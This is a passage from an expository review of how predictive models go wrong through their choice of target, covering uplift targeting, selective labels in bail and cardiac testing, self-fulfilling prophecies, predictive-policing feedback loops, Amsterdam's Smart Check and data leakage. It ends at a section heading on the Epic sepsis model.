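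A larger public-sector experiment shows how much the people who need help can differ from those who respond to it. American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses trials in which the City University of New York sent randomly chosen community-college students texts and emails urging them to apply by the priority deadline. In the 2017 trial, half of the 25,167 students received the reminders, which raised the share applying on time from 37% to 43%. In 2018, the reminders raised it from 38% to 50%.

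The researchers then asked which students the university should have reminded in 2017 if it could reach only half of them. They estimated uplift with a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits students into groups whose responses differ as much as possible and compares reminded with unreminded students in each group. They tested every targeting rule on students whose data they had not used to build it.

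| Half of students chosen for reminders | Share of the full gain captured |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Random | Half |
| Highest uplift according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Highest uplift according to a simpler model built on the forecast | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked worse than choosing students at random. Those reminders raised the share of students who applied on time from 36.5% to about 38.5%, while reminding the students selected with a causal forest raised it to 41.2%. Text messages mostly helped students who were already close to applying, and had less effect on those who had dropped out. Giving priority to the students most likely to apply also worked well, and in larger campaigns it worked better than the causal forest.

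The simpler model in the last row starts with each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A fixed addition to the log-odds changes the probability most when it is near 50%. An addition of 0.3 moves a student from 50% to 57%, but from 5% to only 6.6% and from 95% to only 96.2%. The winning rule therefore used a forecast, but it needed the experiment to show how the forecast related to the effect. The results in the table are estimates from trial data, and the confidence intervals of the two best rules overlap.

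### When past decisions are in the labels

The pneumonia model described earlier, which scored asthmatics as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively, shows how dangerous decision dependency can be. After finding the fault in the 1990s, the team chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network because nobody could check what else the network had learned. In 2015 Caruana and other colleagues returned to the problem with a model that shows each feature's contribution as a separate curve. Asthma again appeared protective, but doctors could now see the term and remove or redraw it. Such editing can fix the faults that a doctor recognises, but it does not show how high an asthmatic's risk would be under ordinary care, and other conditions that prompt early treatment can distort the model in ways that look plausible.

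In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate the missing quantity using more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. After each call, a worker decides whether to investigate the family, using details of the allegation and county records that together provide more than 1,000 features. The outcome was whether someone reported the family again within six months. A standard model learned from all the calls, including those where an investigation had reduced the danger. Their counterfactual model learned only from calls that workers did not investigate, so it estimated E[Y(0) | X].

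Testing the two models posed a problem, because the outcome without an investigation is unknown for every investigated family. Scoring them on the recorded outcomes favours the standard model, which learned to predict exactly those. Scoring them only on uninvestigated families leaves out the cases that workers found most worrying. The researchers' solution was to give every family an estimated outcome:

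s₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − s₀(X))

Here s₀(X) is a model's estimate of the family's risk without an investigation, T is 1 if workers investigated and 0 if they did not, and π(X) is the estimated chance that they would investigate such a family. For an investigated family, the second term is zero and only the estimate remains. For the others, the method adds the error in the estimate, scaled up so that these families also represent similar ones that workers investigated. If workers left only one in four such families alone, each error is multiplied by four. The approach is called doubly robust because the average is right if either s₀ or π is correct.

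The researchers simulated 100,000 cases, so they knew what would have happened without treatment. Treatment cut risk by 90% in the cases that received it, which lowered the overall rate of bad outcomes from 40% to a recorded 17%. The standard model scored better on the usual test, which uses recorded outcomes, but it was worse at predicting untreated risk. The doubly robust test came closest to the true result.

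The same reversal appeared in the Allegheny data. The standard model seemed better on recorded outcomes, but according to the doubly robust test it underestimated the risk of both Black and White families. It also rated more of the uninvestigated families as high-risk than of the families whose children social workers later removed from home. Workers investigated about half of all calls. If they had investigated the half that the standard model ranked highest, they would have missed nearly 50% of the children who ended up in care, compared with 27% if they had used the counterfactual model's ranking. The standard model predicted removal slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.62 for the counterfactual model.

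These last comparisons treat social workers' judgments as a guide to true risk, which is reasonable but not certain. The method also assumes that the data contain everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later outcome. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this, though they think the county's extensive records make it plausible. The assumption could still fail if the decision depended on something unrecorded that also helps predict the outcome, such as a caller's tone of voice.

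Decision dependency can also make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a teacher who wants to know which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without help will appear to raise false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed after tutoring. An auditor who adjusted the model until the error rates matched would make it worse at finding students who need a tutor.

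### Cases with no label at all

Every family in the hotline data had an outcome, although some outcomes reflected an investigation. When labels are selective, some cases have no label at all. The best-known example comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three co-authors. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and New York law requires judges to consider the risk that the defendant will miss a court date. Jailed defendants cannot miss a court date, so they have no label.

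A model trained on released defendants may be wrong about jailed defendants with the same recorded features, because judges see things in the courtroom that are not in the data and may have jailed people for good reasons. The researchers got around this by comparing judges, since some are much more lenient than others and cases reach them more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose more of them to jail, until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They had outcomes for all of these people, so they could compare the algorithm's additional choices with the stricter judge's. In their policy simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

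The same study warned about omitted payoffs. A model trained to predict missed court dates does not account for violent crime, racial disparity or anything else a judge might care about, so it could outperform judges on missed court dates while doing worse overall by their standards. The researchers checked several of these other outcomes and found that the algorithm's gains extended to violent crime and could coincide with smaller racial disparities. These checks answer the objection only for outcomes in the records, which did not include a defendant losing a job or a child being left without a parent.

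Selective labels can reverse a model's ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients with dangerously restricted blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, threading a tube into the heart's arteries, but only in patients they already suspect have the condition. The researchers trained three models on catheterised emergency patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Among these patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770.

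The researchers then applied the models to patients who had received neither catheterisation nor a stress test. With no diagnoses to check the predictions against, they used a major cardiac event or death within 30 days as the outcome. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which means patients with higher scores were, if anything, at lower risk.

The explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Suppose 10% of patients have this invisible disease, whatever their ECG looks like. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 60% of those with invisible disease, because of their symptoms or blood tests, but only 5% of those without it. Of the tested patients in this group, 57% have the disease. Now suppose 40% of patients with abnormal ECGs have heart disease, visible or invisible, and doctors test 90% of them whether or not they have disease. A model trained on tested patients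 will correctly learn that those with normal ECGs are at higher risk, 57% against 40%. Among untested patients the figures are about 4% and 40%, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. These numbers are invented, but the researchers' simulation produced the same reversal with a model that estimated risk perfectly among tested patients.

Their remedy was to change the target. Using data on 18,909 patients from a hospital in Chongqing, China, they trained separate models for different forms of heart disease and applied them to the untested American patients. The models for three types of heart attack had AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709. For unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, the AUC was 0.310. A model trained on a broad label that combined the conditions had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing. Unstable angina made up about 70% of that label's positive cases in the training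 data.

Some of the drop between tested and untested patients may reflect the change of outcome, since cardiac events and deaths are an imperfect guide to missed heart disease. But the Chongqing models were all evaluated on the same outcome in the same untested patients, and those that worked differed from the one that ranked patients backwards only in their training target. The study therefore also gives some support to the first view, because choosing a better label solved much of the problem, though only for researchers who understood how doctors had decided whom to test.

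### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Deploying a model changes decisions, and those decisions affect the outcomes used to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients at the end of life because of its side effects. The hospital decides to keep it for those expected to live longest and trains a model to predict survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

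An example with invented figures shows why nobody might notice the harm. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, growth rate predicts survival with an AUC of 0.60. After the hospital adopts the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, more of them die, which raises the AUC to 0.70. A manager who monitors only the AUC would conclude that the model has improved.

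A beneficial model can seem to get worse in the same way. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the rest have a 10% risk, and a model identifies the first group so that doctors can treat them. If treatment halves the first group's risk to 15%, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If the clinic withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen, heart attacks would increase again.

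Calibration gives a clearer signal, but it is still ambiguous. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30% do after its introduction. Successful treatment of high-risk heart patients would also break calibration, because they would do better than predicted. A loss of calibration therefore shows that something has changed, but telling whether the model helped requires evidence about treatment and outcomes.

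This work consists of theorems and simulations, without data from real patients. The theorems cover a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so they show that such harm can occur but not how often. The setting is still realistic, since doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors withhold ECMO from patients with a predicted survival below 10%, survival in that group may fall further, and nobody will find out whether improvements in the machine could have saved them.

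### When a forecast is enough

Defenders of prediction reply that many decisions really do depend on a forecast. Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Obermeyer and the economist Jens Ludwig set out this case in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). Let π(x, Y) be the payoff from an action x when the outcome is Y. The value of doing slightly more of the action is

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂x)

The first part is the direct payoff from the action, which may depend on Y. The second is the payoff from any change the action causes in Y. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂x is zero and a person deciding whether to carry one needs only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The 2015 paper's medical example was hip and knee replacement, where patients go through surgery and months of recovery before they benefit. A forecast of who will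 die within the year therefore identifies people for whom the operation is probably not worthwhile, even though the operation doesn't affect when they die.

Liu and colleagues accept the umbrella argument and extend it to actions that almost always work. Researchers in Los Angeles predict who is about to become homeless so that the county can offer them cash. If the money nearly always prevents homelessness, E[Y(1) | X] is close to zero for everyone, and the uplift nearly equals the baseline risk. Jail has a similar effect on missed court dates, so the bail study could treat its problem as prediction. The argument is weaker for supervised release, where a defendant goes home under conditions such as electronic monitoring or compulsory meetings. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence that it works as mixed, yet a county in Illinois recommended it using scores that predict what defendants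 will do without it.

A forecast also ranks people correctly if an action reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks lowers a 40% risk by 10 points and a 4% risk by 1 point, so the patients at highest risk gain the most. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite cholesterol-lowering medication as a case where doctors expect benefit to rise with risk. Benefit doesn't rise this way when the action can't help the people at highest risk, like customer J or the students least likely to apply for aid.

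In other cases, people's risk is largely unrelated to how much an intervention would help them. An American programme scored people on unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on them, and sent those with the longest predicted stays to compulsory job-search services and training. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Black and co-authors that improved the forecasts but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Better predictions could not have helped the programme much in choosing people who would gain from the services.

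Uplift is also much harder to estimate than risk. Take a group in which about 40% of people leave with or without an offer. A company needs about 2,300 customers to estimate that risk to within 2 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the offer equally precisely, it needs about 9,200, because it has to split them into two groups and the errors in both averages combine. Effects also tend to be smaller than risks, so an error of 2 points matters more. Athey and colleagues found that their estimates of individual uplift were noisy and poorly calibrated even with tens of thousands of students. A company can make forecasts from existing records, but it usually needs an experiment to estimate uplift reliably.

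This is a good reason to use a forecast as one input, as the best rule in the student-aid study did. It does not justify assuming that the people at highest risk will benefit most, which a small trial can often check. Good estimates also help only if people use them. In an earlier large pilot that Liu and colleagues mention, caseworkers received recommendations for the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but largely ignored them.

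There can also be moral reasons to act on risk. A child-welfare agency has a duty to respond to children in serious danger, even if an investigation would help other children more, and a city may want to house its most vulnerable residents first. The right quantity for these purposes is E[Y(0) | X], and the hotline study shows that E[Y | X] can be a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues ask only that officials who choose this priority defend it openly. In the Illinois data, supervision appeared to reduce missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants, but its estimated effect was larger for White non-Hispanic defendants than for others at similar risk. Officials who supervise the riskiest defendants because they think those defendants deserve more scrutiny are making a moral judgment, which they can't justify by efficiency alone.

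## Third view: some decisions should not rest on a predicted target at all

Choosing a better label or estimating uplift still leaves a model ranking people. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that officials and companies should not use such rankings for important decisions unless the developer can first justify them. Its co-author Solon Barocas also wrote the study of problem formulation with Passi.

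"Predictive optimization" here means using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome, then using that prediction to make a decision about them. A college does this when it ranks applicants by their predicted first-year grades. Training a model to copy admissions officers' past choices doesn't count, because that model predicts no future event. Ranking by predicted grades is attractive partly because it seems to take the politics out of admissions. Critics can call a list of criteria subjective, but this ranking uses whatever best predicts grades.

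To show what can go wrong, the paper describes a hypothetical state that gives driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model to predict speeding violations instead. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods because the address improves a child's score. Parents can't plan when to buy a car, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. With better accident records, the developers could train the model to predict accidents directly, but the other problems would remain.

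### Seven flaws and eight systems

Wang and colleagues list seven flaws they expect to recur in such systems. The last column of the table adds to their list by showing whether each flaw would remain if developers had a label that recorded exactly what they cared about.

| Flaw | Example | With a perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because of a risk score, can make reoffending more likely | Remains |
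| The target differs from the construct | Re-arrest in place of reoffending | Disappears |
| The training data differ from the place of use | Some courts' areas had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in a risk tool's training data | Remains |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice | Remains |
| Performance differs between groups | Innocent members of one group get high scores more often | Remains |
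| People can't contest the result | Defendants can't correct wrong criminal records used by COMPAS | Remains |
| People adapt to the score | Defendants can guess which questionnaire answers look safe | Remains |

The difference between groups can follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a high score and 20% of those with a low score will reoffend. In the first group, 50 people have high scores. Of the 60 people in that group who will not reoffend, 20 have high scores, or 33%. In the second group, 25 people have high scores, and the same calculation gives 10 out of 70, or 14%. The labels are correct and the scores are calibrated. When groups reoffend at different rates, no calibrated model can equalise these errors unless it predicts perfectly.

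Most of the seven flaws are familiar from other critiques, and each has a partial remedy. Wang and colleagues add the argument that these remedies take away the promised benefits of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A lender that wants to learn how loan terms affect repayment has to run an experiment and wait years to see who defaults. A court that wants to offer a real appeal needs staff who can explain the score, check the data and hear the case. This argument is stronger against developers' promises than against prediction itself, since a slow and expensive system could still make better decisions than the one it replaced. Wang and colleagues include such improvements among their alternatives, but note that each takes a system slightly outside the definition. All four researchers also co-authored the working paper by Liu and colleagues.

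Critics also dispute the hip and knee example that supporters of forecasting use. By the supporters' own figures, replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with lower-risk ones would prevent 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, so the prediction would be wrong for almost four in five of the patients turned away.

To find real systems, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, compiled 47 possible examples and studied eight that had serious consequences and enough documentation. According to their project page, the eight score defendants, families reported for child maltreatment, job applicants, students at risk of dropping out, Facebook users at risk of suicide, patients, borrowers and life insurance buyers. The system that scores patients is Optum's ImpactPro, which Obermeyer's team studied. HireVue, which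 scores job applicants, uses a different target for each job, such as sales for sales staff and one-year retention for flight attendants.

The researchers found some evidence of every flaw in every system, but they rate the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for the life-insurance score. They blame this largely on secretive developers and a lack of research. The exercise shows that the flaws are common in prominent systems. It can't show how often the flaws outweigh the systems' benefits, because the researchers didn't measure those benefits.

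Wang and colleagues conclude from this pattern that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful, whereas until now civil society has had to show that it is. They list 27 questions for developers, and those who can't answer them satisfactorily should not be allowed to proceed. The 2023 draft called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the journal abstract, they say instead that it fails "on its own terms", but they keep the same burden of proof. They want more justification when the stakes are higher. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs little, while a court that uses predictions to decide whom to jail needs a great deal, because defendants can't choose another court.

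### Arrests in place of crime

Predictive policing, which uses past police records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, has the same label problem as COMPAS. Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of about 400 people. In late 2013, a commander visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, who had no violent record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. Software that ranks places instead of people, such as PredPol, falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition but depends on the same kind of records.

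Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what those records measure. They compared drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use, which they made by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated use was fairly even across Oakland, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. They also ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. Following its predictions would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

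PredPol based its algorithm on models of earthquakes, where the method works well. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why drug crime is different. Seismographs are everywhere, so scientists find an earthquake wherever it happens, but police mostly discover drug crime where they go to look for it.

Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports the company's reply that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but in making it the company concedes the point about the label. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that Lum and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys provide an independent check, and that their data included crime reports as well as arrests. Residents' reports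 depend less on patrols than arrests do, but people who distrust the police may not call them.

More records of the same kind would not solve this. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of disadvantaged groups from several training sets and, separately, changed some members' favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume. Changing labels did more damage, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. For COMPAS, one of the datasets, the researchers had to treat recorded reoffending as the truth.

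### Two districts with equal crime

Using a model trained on arrests to direct patrols can make arrest records a worse measure of crime. Suppose North and South have the same amount of drug crime, and the police have ten patrols that each make about ten arrests a month wherever they go. In the first month, the police divide the patrols evenly, and North happens to record two more arrests than South. Each month after that, the police move one patrol to the district with more recorded arrests.

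| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Arrests in North | Arrests in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 51 | 49 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 70 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A model that predicts more arrests in North is right every month, but by month 6 the records suggest that South has no drug crime.

A gentler rule would divide the patrols in proportion to each district's share of arrests. This would stop the runaway feedback but not correct an old imbalance. If North started with 70% of arrests because police had always concentrated there, it would get seven of the ten patrols, which would make 70% of the next month's arrests.

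*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop without removing it, while correcting the model's inputs for where police went removes it. In the example, the police could divide arrests by patrols, which in month 2 gives ten arrests per patrol in both North (60/6) and South (40/4). The correction stops working once South has no patrols, because there is nothing left to divide. It also doesn't help if officers in North arrest people for things that officers in South ignore.

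The evidence that feedback loops occur in practice comes mainly from simulations. Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, and found that the algorithm's confidence in the areas it had already chosen kept increasing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models Baltimore and finds that police are spread less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

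The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders studied real deployments in Los Angeles and said the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether software or human analysts chose the locations. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts. It can't show that either sent police to the right places, since analysts often work from the same records as the software.

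PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, but other companies still sell crime forecasts. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover place-based forecasts, which have the most direct feedback loop between patrols and crime records.

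### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Welfare offices have a similar difficulty because they learn about fraud and mistakes only when they investigate. In the Netherlands, a risk-profiling algorithm contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam had begun designing a more careful system, Smart Check, in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened to it.

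Smart Check predicted whether a welfare application was "investigation-worthy". It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The label was weak, and city officials admitted to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that audited the model, that assigning it involved subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases carried the label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Because the label recorded what city staff had concluded, Smart Check was close to a model that copies human judgement. Wang and colleagues treat such models separately, but most of their objections still apply to Smart Check.

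The city left out gender, nationality and age, avoided postcodes, and chose a type of model that people could interpret. It chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because an unnecessary investigation can be distressing and delay payments. On early test data, that share was 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. Among flagged applicants, however, the model was wrong about 39.6% of Dutch citizens and 33.3% of those without Dutch citizenship, so measuring fairness among flagged applicants would have made Dutch citizens the disadvantaged group.

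To reduce the first gap, developers reweighted the training data. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that deserved investigation and more weight to cases that did not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It had wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them. The bias also changed direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women 22% more likely than men. The project team wanted another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and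 later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

Some of this was an engineering fault. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging an application was too low, which the city could easily have changed. The audit gives no such simple explanation for the reversed bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the whole project was a mistake because officials were judging people on behaviour that nobody can predict. But he also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits and have not applied. That algorithm would also make predictions, so at least part of his objection is to what the city does to the people it picks out.

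### The comparison with existing practice

Amsterdam still has to decide which applications to investigate. After stopping the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city could avoid choosing by visiting every applicant at home, as it did until 2007. Police also have to decide where to patrol, whether or not they use a forecast.

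Supporters of prediction argue that human decision-makers also have targets but don't state them. A caseworker who finds an application suspicious is making a prediction that nobody has written down or tested. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a computer program in the 1980s based on its past admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, and a medical journal observed that the program only reflected bias already in the system. The bail study estimated that an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions.

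An explicit target also gives critics something to examine. Because the product had a defined target and a stored score for each patient, Obermeyer's team could show that the score predicted cost instead of illness. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to compare with them. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to remove age and several other variables from the model. The city could not have removed them from a caseworker's impressions. Wang and colleagues accept that formal models can make discrimination more apparent.

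They reply that people can contest a target only if they know about it and have somewhere to complain, and they found no satisfactory process in any of the eight systems. Amsterdam was unusually open, but its disclosures were still unreliable. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but the version last changed in September 2025 still states that the model assesses applications better than staff, which the pilot contradicted. A fixed target can also end debate too early. Human decision-makers can keep arguing about values as they work, whereas a model applies one answer to everyone until somebody changes it.

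Wang and colleagues suggest several replacements for prediction. They propose that a university could hold a lottery among qualified applicants, but doubt that lotteries suit bail. A court could send defendants reminders of their hearings. Their main example is the early American rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, which used simple categories such as age and occupation. Health workers went near the front partly because of their risk and partly as a reward for having faced it, and the public could understand and debate the order. But officials used age because it strongly predicted death, so the categories still relied partly on prediction. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it, but finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using algorithms for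 detection.

The two sides would accept different evidence. Supporters want a direct comparison between a model and the people or rules it would replace. Smart Check failed that test on effectiveness, but nobody has shown that the caseworkers who resumed the work are fairer. Critics want developers to show that acting on the score achieves its purpose where it is used, and that people can get errors corrected, with the cost of corrections included in the accounts. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

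In policing, both tests require a measure of crime that does not depend on where officers went. America's national victim survey includes crimes that nobody reported to the police, but its figures cover only the country as a whole, while police use forecasts to choose between streets.

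## Fourth view: most failures come from data, engineering and inaccurate models

On the fourth view, most failed systems predict badly because their developers trained them on faulty records, made engineering mistakes or did not test them where customers would use them. The hospital product was different. Critics could blame its target, cost, because it predicted cost well. Saying that an inaccurate system had the wrong objective overstates how well it worked, because it implies that the system could have achieved the right one. The remedy on this view is to keep the task and build the system properly, or to withdraw it.

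*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) argues that even critics of AI tend to assume that deployed products work. Auditors of hiring tools, for example, mostly check that a tool selects applicants from each protected group at a rate at least four-fifths that of the group selected most often. They rarely ask whether its scores predict who will do the job well, and a tool that picked applicants at random would pass. The paper makes the same complaint about fears that advanced AI will be given misspecified objectives, which it says assume that the industry can get a system to carry out any clearly stated objective. General-purpose models have become far more capable since 2022, so the complaint now applies better to narrow predictive products, which supply most of the paper's examples, than to general-purpose models.

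The researchers selected 283 incidents from a database of more than 800, keeping those from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a supposedly AI or data-driven system caused harm. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks (such as inferring criminality from a face), engineering failures, failures that appear only after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims by sellers. One engineering failure involved ETS, which ran English exams for international students in Britain and used voice recognition to find students who had sent someone else to take the exam. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. The system was right to target whether someone else took the test, but experts' estimates of its error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.

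Raji and colleagues think describing failures this way helps the people harmed by the failures. It is often easier to measure whether a product works than whether it serves the right values, and a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced the taxonomy and applied it to general-purpose AI.

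However, the taxonomy does not separate bad engineering from bad formulation. It includes problem formulation among engineers' choices and lists many predictive policing tools as practically impossible because nobody has accurate records of when and where crimes occur. Supporters of the first view would say those tools have the wrong label. The 283 cases therefore show how many ways a product can fail, but not that wrong targets are rare. Raji also co-wrote Liu and colleagues' working paper setting out the second view, so the two explanations are not strictly rivals.

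### Data faults that surface late

Developers get less credit for checking data than for building models. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues report this complaint in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, their interview study of people who build high-stakes AI. They call the result a data cascade, which *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) summarises as undervalued data work leading to model failures downstream.

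These faults surface late because test cases usually come from the same source as training cases. *DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for developers, describes a model that seemed to detect Covid-19 reliably but had learned to tell adults from children. If the infected patients in a dataset are mostly adults and the uninfected ones mostly children, a model can score well on training and test cases by judging age. The fault appears only when a hospital uses the model on patients of similar ages.

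A mistake in a dataset's documentation can make a model fail in use even though it tested well. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) reports a long-standing documentation error in a public heart-disease dataset that researchers still use to compare models. If documentation swaps the codes for two kinds of chest pain, a model trained and tested on the file will score just as well, because it learns whatever each code predicts. The error does harm when a clinic follows the documentation to enter its own patients' symptoms, because the model then gets the wrong codes.

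In Idaho, faulty data led to cuts in Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. In 2011 the state tried to build a formula to set limits on this assistance. When some recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts, officials said the formula was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's legal director in Idaho, the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense. The officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results.

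Relabeling is also work on data, but it addresses records that are correct but measure the wrong quantity, such as the hospital's bills. Idaho's records were themselves wrong.

### Test scores that use later information

Leakage occurs when developers train or test a model with information that will not be available when someone uses it. Suppose a hospital wants early warning of a dangerous infection. Of 1,000 past patients, 100 had the infection, and doctors eventually gave antibiotics to 90 of them and to 45 of the other 900. A model that flags everyone with an antibiotic order finds 90% of the infected patients, two-thirds of its flags are correct, and its AUC is 0.925. But the warning is useful only before a doctor suspects an infection, when no antibiotics have been ordered. At that point the model flags no one, and its AUC is 0.5.

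*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) surveys leakage across scientific fields that use machine learning. Engineers have long known that leakage is a leading cause of errors. It is especially damaging in research that uses a model's test score as the evidence for a scientific claim, because an inflated score then leads to a false finding. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, had already shown that published work on predicting civil wars did not hold up. Their survey covers only research, so it doesn't measure how often leakage undermines deployed systems.

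Leakage is close to a formulation error, since defining a task includes deciding which data the model may use. But developers can often fix it by deleting a column or setting an earlier cutoff time for the records, without changing what the model predicts.

### The Epic sepsis model

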